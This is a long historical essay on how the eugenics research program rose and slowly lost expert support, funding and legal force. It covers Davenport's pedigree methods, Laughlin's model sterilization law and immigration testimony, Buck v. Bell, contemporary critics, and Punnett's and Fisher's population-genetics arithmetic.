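# How Expert Communities Abandon Harmful Research Programs: The Slow End of Eugenics and the Question for AI

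## What eugenics was and what it means for a research program to end

Eugenics was a scientific and political movement that aimed to improve the heredity of human populations by influencing who had children. It began in Britain in the late nineteenth century and spread through most industrial countries after 1900. It was most respected between about 1910 and 1930, when universities established chairs in it, rich families and foundations paid for its research, and legislatures passed laws based on its conclusions. By the end of the 1930s it had lost most of its scientific reputation in the United States, but several states kept their sterilization laws into the 1970s, and Oregon kept one until 1983.

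### Galton's proposal

Francis Galton, an English polymath and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from a Greek term for good birth. In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) described a science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race". He wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their proportion to the next generation. He thought eugenics could avoid moral disputes because everyone agrees that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. But he also proposed to rank the classes of society by "civic usefulness", and people can agree about health without agreeing on how to do that.

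Positive eugenics meant encouraging favored people to have more children. Galton's proposals leaned this way. He wanted a "golden book" of thriving families, and he counted a family as large if it had at least three adult sons. Negative eugenics meant reducing births among people eugenicists judged unfit, through confinement, restrictions on marriage or immigration, or surgery. Of these methods, Britain adopted only confinement. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* lists among the early successes of London's Eugenics Education Society, let the authorities institutionalize "feeble-minded" people indefinitely but not sterilize them.

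Galton wanted eugenics to become familiar first as an academic question, then to be taken seriously as a practical proposal, and only then to enter "the national conscience, like a new religion". He warned that hasty action would raise hopes that were bound to fail and would discredit the science. American legislators moved faster, and Indiana passed the first law for compulsory sterilization (surgery to prevent people from having children, which the state orders or presses on them without their free consent) in 1907, three years before the country's main eugenics research office opened.

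Historians use the term "mainline eugenics" for the form that dominated until about 1930. Its adherents traced social and mental traits to simple heredity and ranked classes and races accordingly. From the 1930s, it was replaced by reform eugenics, which dropped the open racism and the simple claims about genes but kept the aim of improving heredity.

### Pearson, Davenport and Laughlin

Karl Pearson, a statistician at University College London, chaired Galton's 1904 lecture and became his successor. In 1907 he took over Galton's eugenics office and, according to English Heritage's *Blue Plaque Stories*, renamed it the Galton Laboratory for National Eugenics. Cain's *Eugenics Money at UCL from Francis Galton* shows that Galton's will asked that the new professorship of eugenics go first to Pearson, who took it up in 1911. Pearson also founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics*. He measured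 how strongly relatives resemble one another and distrusted the new genetics. He insisted that researchers must measure the influence of heredity and not assume it, but he had already reached his own conclusion. A reviewer in *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909) quoted it as "nature dominates nurture".

Charles Davenport, an American zoologist who had taught at Harvard and Chicago, spent part of a sabbatical year with Galton and Pearson but adopted Mendelian genetics instead of their approach. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which botanists rediscovered in 1900, had shown that some traits depend on a pair of factors, one from each parent. A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit the same variant from both parents, and people with one copy are unaffected carriers. Davenport found such patterns almost everywhere he looked. As late as 1919, he described thalassophilia, or love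 of the sea, as a single inherited factor in the families of naval officers. The historian Garland Allen uses this example and several others in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011) to show how far the simplification went.

Davenport was good at raising money. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation, had funded his Station for Experimental Evolution since 1904. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railroad magnate, paid for the Eugenics Record Office, which he opened at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in October 1910. She later gave the office to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*. Davenport hired Harry Laughlin as superintendent. Laughlin, a former agriculture teacher with a passion for breeding chickens and racehorses, later took the office's files to legislatures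 and courts.

Eugenics was part of mainstream science. The First International Eugenics Congress met in London in 1912, and the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Eugenics* puts attendance at more than 400, with Winston Churchill and Alexander Graham Bell among them. A second congress met at the American Museum of Natural History in New York in 1921. Reginald Punnett, the geneticist known for the Punnett square, thought the evidence pointed to simple Mendelian inheritance of feeblemindedness. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on heredity, supported the Eugenics Record Office in its early years. The Harvard geneticist William Castle called his 1916 college textbook *Genetics and Eugenics*. George Hunter's *A Civic Biology* (1914), the schoolbook at the center of the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution, had a section on eugenics.

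Historians disagree about how complete the consensus was. Allen stresses that scientists and laypeople criticized eugenics openly all along. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*, following the historian Diane Paul, describes outspoken geneticists such as Morgan as exceptions and states that most scientists respected the office until the late 1930s. Both accounts can be right, because the criticism was published but most scientists did not join it. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, declined Davenport's invitation to the 1921 congress because he wondered whether genetics and eugenics should stay separate. His refusal distanced his own field from eugenics but did not challenge eugenics itself.

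### How a family tree became proof

The Record Office focused on feeblemindedness, a vague diagnosis that covered low test scores, poverty and conduct that respectable people disapproved of. To show that it was inherited, the office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924. Many were women with science degrees who had few other careers open to them.

*The Study of Human Heredity* (Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues, 1911) set out the method. The field worker read an inmate's file, then visited the inmate in the ward "in the manner of a friendly visit" to collect relatives' addresses. Next she went to the family's home and interviewed relatives, friends and the family doctor. She was to let minor details go if pressing for them might make her unwelcome next time. If she came across other "defectives" who seemed to need an institution, she filed their names and addresses too.

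Back at her desk she drew a chart, with squares for men, circles for women and a line for each set of siblings. She used letters to record what she had learned: F for feeble-minded, A for alcoholic, C for criminalistic, W for vagrant, Sx for sexually immoral. She filled in the symbol of anyone who showed the trait under study.

She then compared the chart with Mendel's ratios. If feeblemindedness is recessive, two affected parents should have only affected children. An affected parent and a parent who carries no copy should have no affected children. Two carriers should have, on average, one affected child in four. The awkward case was a feebleminded child whose parents both seemed normal. Under the hypothesis, both parents were carriers and each probably had a feebleminded ancestor, so Davenport and colleagues told her to search both families for one.

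Parts of the manual are careful. Davenport and colleagues warned field workers not to let Mendel's rules prejudice their judgment, asked for a second witness to each statement, and reserved the word "normal" for people about whom they had trustworthy evidence. But they listed feeblemindedness among the known recessive defects, then a page later called its recessiveness a hypothesis to test. Because the diagnosis was so elastic and field workers had instructions to keep looking until they found an affected relative, few families could contradict the hypothesis, as critics began to point out in 1913.

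### From pedigree to statute

By the early 1920s a number of American states had sterilization laws that they hardly used. Courts had struck some down, and others were too muddled to apply. Harry Laughlin studied these failures and in 1922 published a model law designed to survive a constitutional challenge. The historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces it in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*. It names ten "socially inadequate" classes, among them the feeble-minded, the epileptic, the blind, the deaf, and dependents such as orphans, tramps and paupers. (Laughlin himself had epilepsy.) A State Eugenicist with the power to arrest people would investigate the whole population and bring cases to court, where either side could request a six-person jury, which would decide by majority.

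The model law's key term is "potential parent of socially inadequate offspring". A person met this definition if at least a quarter of their possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or if at least half would carry the responsible genes without showing any effect. A carrier of a recessive gene passes it on to half of their children on average, so the law reached healthy people based on their relatives' charts.

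The House committee on immigration also made Laughlin its "expert eugenics agent". In November 1922 he told the committee that he had measured the "relative soundness" of immigrant groups by counting their members in prisons, asylums and other institutions. Allen points out in *Flaws in Eugenics Research* that Laughlin took these counts from 1921 but his population figures from the 1910 census, when southern and eastern Europeans made up a much smaller share of the country. The mismatch alone would have made those groups look degenerate. The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, nevertheless found the data "biologically and statistically thorough, and apparently sound", according to the transcript of Laughlin's *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*.

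Congress passed the Johnson-Reed Act in 1924. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Immigration Act of 1924 (The Johnson-Reed Act)*, the act gave each nationality a yearly quota of 2 percent of its numbers in the 1890 census and shut out immigrants from Asia entirely. The previous law, from 1921, had set the quota at 3 percent of the 1910 figure. Moving the census back twenty years cut the quotas for Italians, Poles and Russian Jews, most of whom had arrived later. Laughlin's influence on the act is easy to overstate, because Congress had adopted quotas before he presented his study of the institutions and the restrictionists wanted tighter ones regardless. His figures let them present that preference as a matter of biology.

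Sterilization reached the Supreme Court through a case that its supporters arranged. In 1924 Virginia passed a law based on Laughlin's model. It was narrower than his draft, applying only to inmates of state institutions. Albert Priddy, who ran the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, wanted a court to approve the law before he used it widely, and he chose eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck for the test case. Her foster parents had sent her to the colony after she became pregnant; she said their nephew had raped her. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, her lawyer was a former member of the colony's board who supported sterilization, and he called no witnesses.

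Laughlin gave his expert opinion by deposition, working from facts that Priddy supplied. His *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck* rests on little evidence. Priddy admitted in his notes that "satisfactory data" on the family were impossible to get, but still called the line of bad heredity "conclusive and unbroken" on the mother's side. From this Laughlin reasoned that a feeble-minded mother with more than one feeble-minded child was overwhelming evidence of inheritance. He also argued that upbringing could not be the cause, because Buck had left her mother at four for a better home and still reached "only" the sixth grade. According to the same record, however, she attended school for five years, so reaching the sixth grade was ordinary progress.

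The Court upheld the order by eight votes to one. Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and added: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Without examining the science, he accepted the legislature's declaration that heredity mattered and the lower court's finding that Buck was a likely parent of inadequate children. Each institution relied on the one before it, and the original source was a superintendent's notes. The colony's new head, John Bell, operated on Buck that October. Historians have since found evidence that neither Buck nor her daughter Vivian had any mental illness. Vivian made her school's honor roll before she died at eight.

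### Research programs and their endings

Most of the vocabulary for describing how a research program ends comes from two writers. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for the framework that a research community takes for granted when it chooses problems and judges results. Researchers working within a paradigm tend to blame a failed result on the data or on the person who got it. In Kuhn's account, contrary evidence alone does not make them abandon the paradigm; they abandon it when a rival is available to replace it.

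In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos described research programs as having a "hard core" that members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of lesser claims that they revise under pressure. A program is healthy while the revisions lead to new discoveries, and it degenerates once they only explain away failures. Lakatos declined to say when staying with a program becomes irrational. The hard core of eugenics was the belief that heredity largely fixes people's social worth, so society ought to manage reproduction. Davenport's claim that a single gene caused feeblemindedness belonged to the protective belt, so a eugenicist could abandon it without abandoning eugenics.

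Lakatos was writing about theories, but eugenics also had methods, offices, journals, funders and laws. "Research program" here means the shared assumptions and aims that organize a community's work over years, and the institutions that serve them. Such a program has four endings. Expert belief ends when most specialists stop treating its core claims as serious possibilities. Funding ends when funders withdraw. Its name and organizations end when societies, journals and chairs close or change their names, though much the same people may go on doing much the same work. Its practices and laws end when doctors stop operating and legislatures repeal the statutes.

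The endings need not come together, or in that order, because different people control them. The state legislators who can repeal a sterilization law, for example, do not follow genetics journals. The useful measure is the lag, the number of years between strong published criticism and each ending. Pearson's own laboratory attacked Davenport's work in print in 1913. The Carnegie Institution stopped funding the Record Office at the end of 1939, a lag of 26 years. Oregon repealed its sterilization law in 1983, a lag of 70 years.

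### Mistaken and harmful

The National Human Genome Research Institute calls eugenics "immoral and pseudoscientific". Those are two charges, and they need separate evidence.

The case that eugenics was mistaken rests on biology. Pedigrees cannot separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on through poverty, diet or example. Most human traits depend on many genes and on the environment, as the historian Peter Bowler explains in the British Academy's *How the history of genetics charts the rise and fall of eugenics* (2019). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Huntington's disease is the only one of the chief grounds for sterilization in North American laws that follows a single-gene pattern, and it appears only in an amendment that Alberta passed in 1942.

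The case that eugenics was harmful is that governments confined people, turned them away at the border, or operated on them without consent. These acts would have been harmful even if the biology had been right. If Carrie Buck had carried a gene for low intelligence, Virginia would still have sterilized her for a purpose that was not hers. A false claim can also do little damage, as did the claim that a gene causes love of the sea.

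Critics of eugenics at the time objected for different reasons. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, complained in 1929 that American states had let moral disapproval "masquerade in the guise of science", but he left open the possibility of wider sterilization laws once knowledge improved. In an encyclical at the end of 1930, Pope Pius XI condemned those who put eugenics before higher aims, an objection that no advance in genetics could have answered. Geneticists who shared only Russell's complaint could answer it by improving the science, without giving up the eugenic goal.

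## How scientific criticism worked and whom it moved

The first sustained attack on Charles Davenport's research came from people who wanted eugenics to succeed. In 1913 David Heron, who worked in Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, published a 62-page pamphlet against the American claim that feeblemindedness is a recessive trait. He wrote that he had "the highest hopes" for eugenics and feared that work of this quality would put it "entirely outside the pale of true science".

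### Heron's pamphlet and its reception

Heron checked Davenport's conclusions against the Record Office's own tables, looking at couples who were both feebleminded and so, if Davenport was right, should have had only feebleminded children. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* reports that he found 10 exceptions in one set of 112 cases and 15 in another set of 22. The theory could survive a few exceptions, since a field worker may misjudge a child or record the wrong father, but not 15 in 22 cases.

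The tables also contradicted one another. People listed as having "died early" on one page were listed as married with twelve children on another. Davenport classed alcoholism as normal, as a latent defect or as a patent one, depending on which label fit the theory at that point. Heron blamed part of this on the instruction to keep searching a family until an affected relative turned up.

Heron also attacked Davenport's practical advice, "Weakness should marry strength". If the trait really is recessive, the children of such a marriage look healthy but all carry the variant, so the defect spreads through the population unseen. Heron was therefore partly objecting that Davenport's genetics made for bad eugenics. A year later Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm published a second pamphlet. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of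 Mental Defect*, they used mental test results to argue that defect blends gradually into normal ability, which would mean there was no separate condition for a single gene to cause.

People in the field knew about the pamphlets. The British weekly *The Hospital* ran *A Criticism of the New Nomenclature* (1914) in the week the Mental Deficiency Act came into force, and found "a great deal that is of interest" in them. But a year later, the editor of the American *Journal of Heredity*, in the review *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), called Henry Goddard's recent work "the most noteworthy by far". Goddard, a psychologist at a training school for feebleminded children in New Jersey, was the other main target of the London attack. The editor thought Goddard's pedigrees of 327 children were complete enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

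Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, point out that Heron and Pearson had identified most of the errors for which the Mendelian eugenicists are now notorious, so seeing those errors did not require better genetics. Spencer and Paul ask why the objections had so little effect, and look for the answer in the social conditions that a scientific critique needs to work. One condition is probably a critic whom the other side cannot dismiss. Pearson had spent years disputing Mendelian genetics in general, and American geneticists had built their careers on it. They could read Heron's pamphlet as a continuation of that dispute, and Allen acknowledges that some lingering suspicion of Mendelism may have influenced it.

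### From private letters to public statements

The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan was harder to dismiss, because he was the leading Mendelian experimenter in the United States and a friend of Davenport. In January 1915 he wrote to Davenport to complain that the *Journal of Heredity* was printing "reckless statements" and much else that he thought unreliable. That year he also resigned from the American Breeders' Association's committee on animal breeding, because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify. He resigned by letter too, and the public did not hear about it.

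Others also kept their doubts to their correspondence, and readers of the popular press could reasonably conclude that geneticists as a body approved of eugenics. In *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics*, the physician and historian Thomas Matthew Morgan (2024) suggests that they may have thought they could not win, wanted to spend the time on their own research, or feared offending funders and politicians who favored eugenics. He also warns against reading silence as consent, since some may have thought private criticism more effective than a public fight. Even so, Davenport went on publishing as before.

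In a 1916 article in *Scientific Monthly*, the anthropologist Franz Boas of Columbia University argued that eugenicists should first have found out which traits are hereditary. Instead, they had made "Nature not nurture" a dogma, assuming that a trait was inherited and arguing only about the pattern of inheritance. Davenport did this the same year when he published pedigrees for the "inheritance" of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. Pellagra runs in families because family members eat the same meals.

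By the early 1920s Congress was debating immigration, and claims about heredity mattered outside the journals. Psychologists under Robert Yerkes had given intelligence tests to about 1.7 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, analyzed the results in 1923 and found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. He concluded that the quality of immigrants had been falling for decades. The journalist Walter Lippmann looked at the same results and found that scores correlated much more closely with years of schooling than with length of residence. They also correlated with the supply of schools in each region. Lippmann knew that a correlation does not establish a cause, but he objected that Brigham and his colleagues had never made the comparison, although education was the obvious alternative explanation to heredity.

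Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote testimony for the House immigration committee to counter Harry Laughlin's claims about southern and eastern Europeans, and turned part of it into an article in 1924. He attacked the "unit character", the idea that each trait has its own gene. Early Mendelians had seen that a change in one gene could change one visible trait, and had concluded that the gene somehow contained the trait. Jennings wrote that "the doctrine is dead", and that informed geneticists had dropped it ten or fifteen years before. By then they knew that one gene can affect several traits and several genes can affect one trait. He added that the same genes produce different results under different conditions, as experimenters could see in fruit flies raised at slightly different temperatures. In 1925 he wrote that an adult's characteristics are no more present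 in the germ cells than a car is present in metal ore.

Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, criticized Laughlin's prison figures in the same year. Laughlin had scored each nationality by dividing its share of prison inmates by its share of the population, and he took a score above 1.0 as evidence of an inherited tendency to crime. Gilman noticed that Laughlin had compared 1921 prison counts with the 1910 census and had not corrected for age or sex. In 1916 state and federal prisons held twelve times as many men as women, and immigrant men often came ahead of their families.

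Suppose a country is half male, its men are twelve times as likely as its women to be in prison, and an immigrant group there is 70 percent male. Even if the group's men are exactly as law-abiding as other men, and its women as other women, its imprisonment rate will be about 1.34 times the country's. Age would push the figure up further, because both prisoners and immigrants were mostly young. Gilman also found that prisons in the northeast, where immigrants were concentrated, had answered Laughlin's questionnaire at a higher rate than prisons elsewhere, and that Laughlin had printed the standard errors of his percentages but ignored them, even where they were large.

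Laughlin defended using the 1910 census by arguing that newcomers need time to commit a crime and reach prison, so the 1920 count would have made immigrant groups look better than they were. This argument has some merit for people who arrived in 1919 or 1920. But someone who arrived in 1911 had ten years in which to be arrested, and could appear among Laughlin's prisoners but not in his population figures. The quotas passed even though the committee had Jennings's testimony as well as Laughlin's.

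Morgan published his objections in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925), ten years after his letters to Davenport. He accepted that a great many human defects are inherited, such as one family's short forefinger, which had a pedigree going back to 1764. Such cases are convincing because anybody can see whether a finger is short. Even hair color is a problem, he wrote, because it changes with age and people may misremember a grandparent's hair in middle age. He would not trust questionnaires on hair color until there was a better standard than the popular names for shades.

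This casts doubt on any chart of feeblemindedness. Morgan called it "extravagant" to claim that a single Mendelian factor caused the condition when nobody could say where it began and ended. K. L. Kenrick, a British writer, had made the same point about definition in 1914. Morgan was equally critical of the famous pedigrees of degenerate families, because those families had lived in demoralizing conditions that could have ruined average people. Their troubles, he thought, might be "communicated rather than inherited". He also thought that social reform might reduce some of these troubles faster than breeding could. In 1932 he drew a comparison with cholera, which people could in principle be bred to resist, but which had been dealt with more quickly by cleaning up the water.

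Dissent had reached Davenport's own institution by 1928, when Oscar Riddle, a physiologist at the Station for Experimental Evolution, told a eugenics conference that the conditions in which a gene operates matter as much as the gene. Allen finds that published criticism became much more common after 1925 and suggests two causes, the open bigotry of the immigration debates and the Supreme Court's approval of sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*. The immigration debates explain more, since Lippmann, Jennings, Gilman and Morgan had all published before the Court ruled in 1927. Critics seem to have gone public when they saw what legislators were doing with the science, and most of the criticism appeared only after Congress had set the immigration quotas in 1924.

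The most thorough professional verdict came in 1936 in *Eugenical Sterilization*, a report by a committee of the American Neurological Association under Abraham Myerson, a neurologist at Tufts College Medical School. The committee reviewed the evidence on insanity and mental defect and found no single trait underlying the various psychoses. It also noted that the effect of any one gene depends on many others, which nobody could sort out in humans without breeding experiments. It judged much of the existing research "entirely invalid" and of "only historical significance", and named Davenport and the Cold Spring Harbor school. Heron had made most of these criticisms in 1913.

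### The arithmetic of a recessive trait

One criticism, unlike the others, accepted the eugenicists' biology for the sake of argument. If feeblemindedness were a single recessive trait, and a government could stop every affected person from having children, how fast would the trait disappear?

Let *q* be the share of the harmful variant among all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners at random with respect to the trait, the proportions in each generation are:

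- affected people, with two copies of the variant: *q*²
- carriers, with one copy: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- people with no copy: (1 − *q*)²

If affected people have no children, all parents come from the other two groups, which together make up 1 − *q*² of the population. Half of a carrier's copies are the harmful variant, so its share in the next generation is *q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²), which simplifies to *q* / (1 + *q*). Put the other way up, 1/*q* rises by exactly one in each generation. After *n* generations,

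*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n*·*q*₀).

If 1 percent of people are affected at the start, *q*₀ is 0.1, and the numbers run as follows.

| Generations | Share of the variant (*q*) | Affected people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 306 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

Progress slows because most copies of the variant are in healthy carriers, who are not sterilized. Carriers hold nine of every ten copies at the start and 99 of every hundred once only one person in 10,000 has the trait. By then, sterilizing the remaining affected people hardly changes the total number of copies.

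Reginald Punnett published figures of this kind in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had helped to work out the random-mating proportions. Each tenfold reduction took longer than the last: 22 generations, then 68, then 216. For the United States he took an estimate of three feebleminded people per thousand, from the Harvard geneticist Edward East, and calculated that it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to get down to one in 100,000. (The formula gives 298 generations, which at 27 years each does come to about 8,000 years.)

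Punnett, a committed eugenicist, concluded that the project needed a better method, not that it was hopeless. He proposed finding the carriers and restricting their reproduction too. By East's estimate, about one American in ten would have been a carrier, or around 35 for every affected person.

*The Biology of Stupidity* (Barker, 1989) works out where such a search might have led. Goddard's best-known book, *The Kallikak Family* (1912), traced two lines of descent from one man. It described the line from his affair in the 1770s with a supposedly feebleminded girl as full of defectives, and the line from his respectable marriage as sound. But the girl's son was feebleminded, so on Goddard's theory the father must have been a carrier. Each of his seven legitimate children had an even chance of inheriting the variant, so the chance that none did was one in 128. If Goddard was right about heredity,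 the respectable line almost certainly carried the defect as well.

### Fisher's 17 percent

Opponents of sterilization in Britain quickly took up Punnett's 8,000-year projection. The Central Association for Mental Welfare, a charity, put his projections in its pamphlets, and speakers used them in a debate at the British Medical Association in 1923. Some opponents wanted segregation instead. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Mental Defectives* (1926) reported a letter in which eminent doctors recommended segregation as the only remedy, arguing that sterilization would not solve the problem because most defectives had sound parents. But segregation, like sterilization, reduces the trait by stopping affected people from having children, so it has the same limit.

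Ronald Fisher, a statistician and a leading member of the Eugenics Society (the renamed Eugenics Education Society), replied to Punnett in 1924. He kept Punnett's assumptions but asked what would happen in the first few generations instead of the first few thousand years. He calculated that if 1 percent of people were affected at the start, the number of cases would fall by 17.4 percent in one generation and by more than 40 percent in three. Both figures match the table above. Fisher added that if only 30 people in 10,000 were affected at the start, cases would still fall by "over 11 per cent" in the first generation. That figure is slightly too high, since the formula gives 10.1 percent.

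He then disputed the assumptions. He argued that feebleminded people do not choose partners at random but sink to the lowest social class and marry one another. He used Goddard's data for the claim about marriage. Since two affected parents have only affected children, he reasoned, such marriages concentrate the variant in fewer families, where sterilization reaches more of it. He also denied that one gene explained every case, though he thought there was good evidence that a single recessive gene caused some cases.

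Fisher's correction was fair, and the common claim that this mathematics proved sterilization useless is too strong. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*, for example, states that the equation showed that sterilizing affected people "would never appreciably reduce" mental defect, but a fall of a sixth in one generation is appreciable. That figure, however, depends on conditions that did not hold. It assumes that every affected person stops having children, while the Eugenics Society was asking for a voluntary law. It also assumes that affected people would otherwise have as many children as everybody else, though Britain was already confining many of them. Most importantly, it assumes a single recessive trait that affects one person in a hundred, a frequency that Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, judge too high for any such trait. Morgan's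 textbook put the frequency of albinism, a recessive condition, at between one in 5,000 and one in 30,000. At one in 20,000, the first generation of sterilization would reduce cases by 1.4 percent.

The Eugenics Society reprinted Fisher's article in the thousands. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces the estimate through the society's correspondence. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors how complicated genetics was. In July 1930 Mallet called the estimate one of the society's chief weapons. By October, Fisher observed that most of the committee would be afraid to mention it.

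Doctors who worked in institutions had brought about the change. Frank Gill, who ran one in Lancashire, reported that very few parents of its 2,500 inmates were certifiable. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, estimated that about one in twenty certified defectives had a certified parent, and called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". These observations tested the theory better than either man seems to have realized. If the trait is recessive, affects 1 percent of people and has no influence on whom they marry, then 19 of every 100 affected people should have at least one affected parent. Fisher's point about marriage would raise that number, but Tredgold found only about five. Some of the gap may come from the records, since the act that set up certification came into force only in 1914 and many parents had probably never been examined. Even so, the observation counts against the premise that Punnett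 and Fisher shared.

The society dropped the number from the next edition of its pamphlet but continued its campaign. Its sterilization bill failed in the House of Commons in July 1931, by 167 votes to 89, with most of the votes against coming from the Labour Party. One stated objection was that people certified as mentally deficient could not knowingly consent, which did not depend on any estimate of the effect on later generations. The society then changed its argument to one of equal access, saying that rich people could buy the operation privately and poor people could not.

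A government committee under Laurence Brock, with Fisher as a member, reexamined the question and reported in 1934. Its members dismissed Goddard's work as "unscientific" and his instructions to field workers as "tendentious", much as Heron had criticized the Americans in 1913. They then unanimously recommended legalizing voluntary sterilization, including for people likely to transmit mental defect. Parliament never acted on the report.

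A correct calculation could not settle the policy. A government could use it to estimate how many fewer cases to expect under certain assumptions, but people disagreed about what such a reduction was worth. Fisher thought cutting public expense and misery by a sixth in one generation was plenty, while Punnett thought the slow progress called for stronger measures. Someone who believed that feebleminded people made bad parents could want to stop them from having children without any theory of heredity. Opponents who relied on the 8,000-year figure had in effect accepted that a quicker method would be fine, which left their argument vulnerable when Fisher offered a more encouraging number. The objection about consent did not depend on how quickly the method worked.

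*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* draws on Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer's work on how eugenicists dealt with this mathematics. It argues that supporters of eugenics often accommodated new genetic knowledge, or even made use of it. Fisher did so when he made the model more realistic and got a larger effect. But in the 1940s and 1950s the psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose used Fisher's method for dividing variation into its causes to study mental defect. He found that the resemblance between parents and children was too weak to fit a simple model in which many genes add up, and that some of it came from shared homes. He concluded that a slight improvement in living conditions could outweigh any effect of selection. This argument undermined eugenics more deeply than Punnett's arithmetic because it removed the assumption that the trait was a matter of heredity.

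### Whom the criticism moved

Two prominent figures, Goddard and Brigham, publicly changed their minds. Goddard had tested groups of immigrants and classified about 80 percent of the Jews, Hungarians, Italians and Russians among them as feebleminded. In a 1928 paper, *Feeblemindedness: A Question of Definition*, he accepted that the milder cases were curable and did not generally belong in institutions, and he joked that he had "gone over to the enemy". In 1930, Brigham declared that comparisons of national groups based on the existing tests were unsound, and that his own 1923 study was "without foundation". Both retractions were honorable, but they came too late for the people the earlier claims had hurt. Allen notes that immigration officers had sent people home, and institutions had locked others up, based on Goddard's test. The 1924 quotas stayed in force after Brigham withdrew the analysis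 that had seemed to support them.

Davenport and Laughlin never recanted. Allen describes the mainline eugenicists as defensive under criticism, with hardly any change between their earliest and latest writings. Davenport did learn to make concessions. In a 1928 article on crime, he granted that what counts as a crime varies between societies and that heredity and environment probably both play a part in every case, but he spent the rest of the article on hereditary criminals. In a study of racial mixture in Jamaica, published in 1929, he claimed that people of mixed descent varied more in their physical traits than black or white people. The anthropologist Wilson Wallis pointed out in 1938 that Davenport had compared the groups' spreads without adjusting for their different averages. When Wallis divided each spread by its group's average, most traits varied less in the mixed group.

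Davenport may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to follow his critics. Thomas Matthew Morgan compared the papers of Davenport and his friend Thomas Hunt Morgan and concluded that the two men understood scientific method in much the same way but differed over politics and social values. On this view, Davenport wrote as a careful scientist or as an advocate depending on what he wanted. This is one historian's reading of two men. If it is right, another refutation would have done little good, because Davenport already understood the scientific method behind it.

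The critics' views on policy had changed less than their sharpest criticisms suggest. Barker places both Jennings, who had pronounced the unit character dead, and William Bateson among the geneticists who still favored stopping feebleminded people from having children. Bateson had kept genetics at a distance from eugenic societies, and historians often cite him as an opponent of the movement, but in a 1914 address he called feebleminded couples "social vermin" whose unions the state should not allow. Many geneticists rejected Davenport's evidence but still supported much of his policy, so a legislator who asked them whether the feebleminded should have children would have heard roughly the same answer as before.

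Historians disagree about how much the criticism achieved. Kenneth Ludmerer's *Genetics and American Society* (1972) is usually cited for the view that the growth of genetics brought eugenics down. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* rejects this as a comforting story, because eugenic organizations and sterilization programs both continued after the war. Allen takes a middle position. He thinks that the little criticism published before 1920 probably had no real influence, but that the later criticism at least showed that geneticists were not united. The later criticism also seems to have persuaded some younger eugenicists to drop the open racism. He doubts that it had much effect on the general public, since high school biology textbooks still taught eugenic ideas in the 1940s and 1950s.

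Allen believes that earlier and more public criticism would have helped. He cites the case of Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who argued in 1969 that differences in IQ scores between black and white Americans were largely genetic. Geneticists and psychologists publicly attacked the statistics within a few years, and Allen credits them with limiting the theory's life to about a decade. The comparison is suggestive but not very strong, because Davenport had an endowed office, a staff and laws in force, while Jensen had only an article and some supporters. Allen himself also notes that *The Bell Curve* revived Jensen's argument in 1994.

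Allen does think scientific criticism probably influenced the philanthropic foundations, above all the Carnegie Institution, which was funding the Record Office. The institution's president could ask geneticists for their opinions in confidence, and they could answer frankly without a public quarrel. Allen cannot say how much their answers affected the outcome, but he finds it hard to imagine that they had no effect.

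## How funders withdrew

Private donors funded the Eugenics Record Office throughout its 29 years. The Carnegie Institution, which took over the office in 1918, kept paying for ten years after its president first appointed a committee to examine it. Withdrawing funding could have been the quickest of the four endings, because donors could stop at any time without passing a law or winning a public argument.

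### The Harriman gift

Davenport met Mary Harriman through her daughter, who had studied at Cold Spring Harbor. In a 1931 letter quoted by the historian Thomas Matthew Morgan, he recalled settling the plan with Harriman in the autumn of 1909 and the spring of 1910. Harriman's father had been interested in breeding racehorses, and she thought the laws of heredity in horses "equally applicable to man". In May 1910 Davenport also sent his booklet on eugenics to the banker J. P. Morgan Jr., asking him to join "a lady of New York, of large means", and the banker gave money too.

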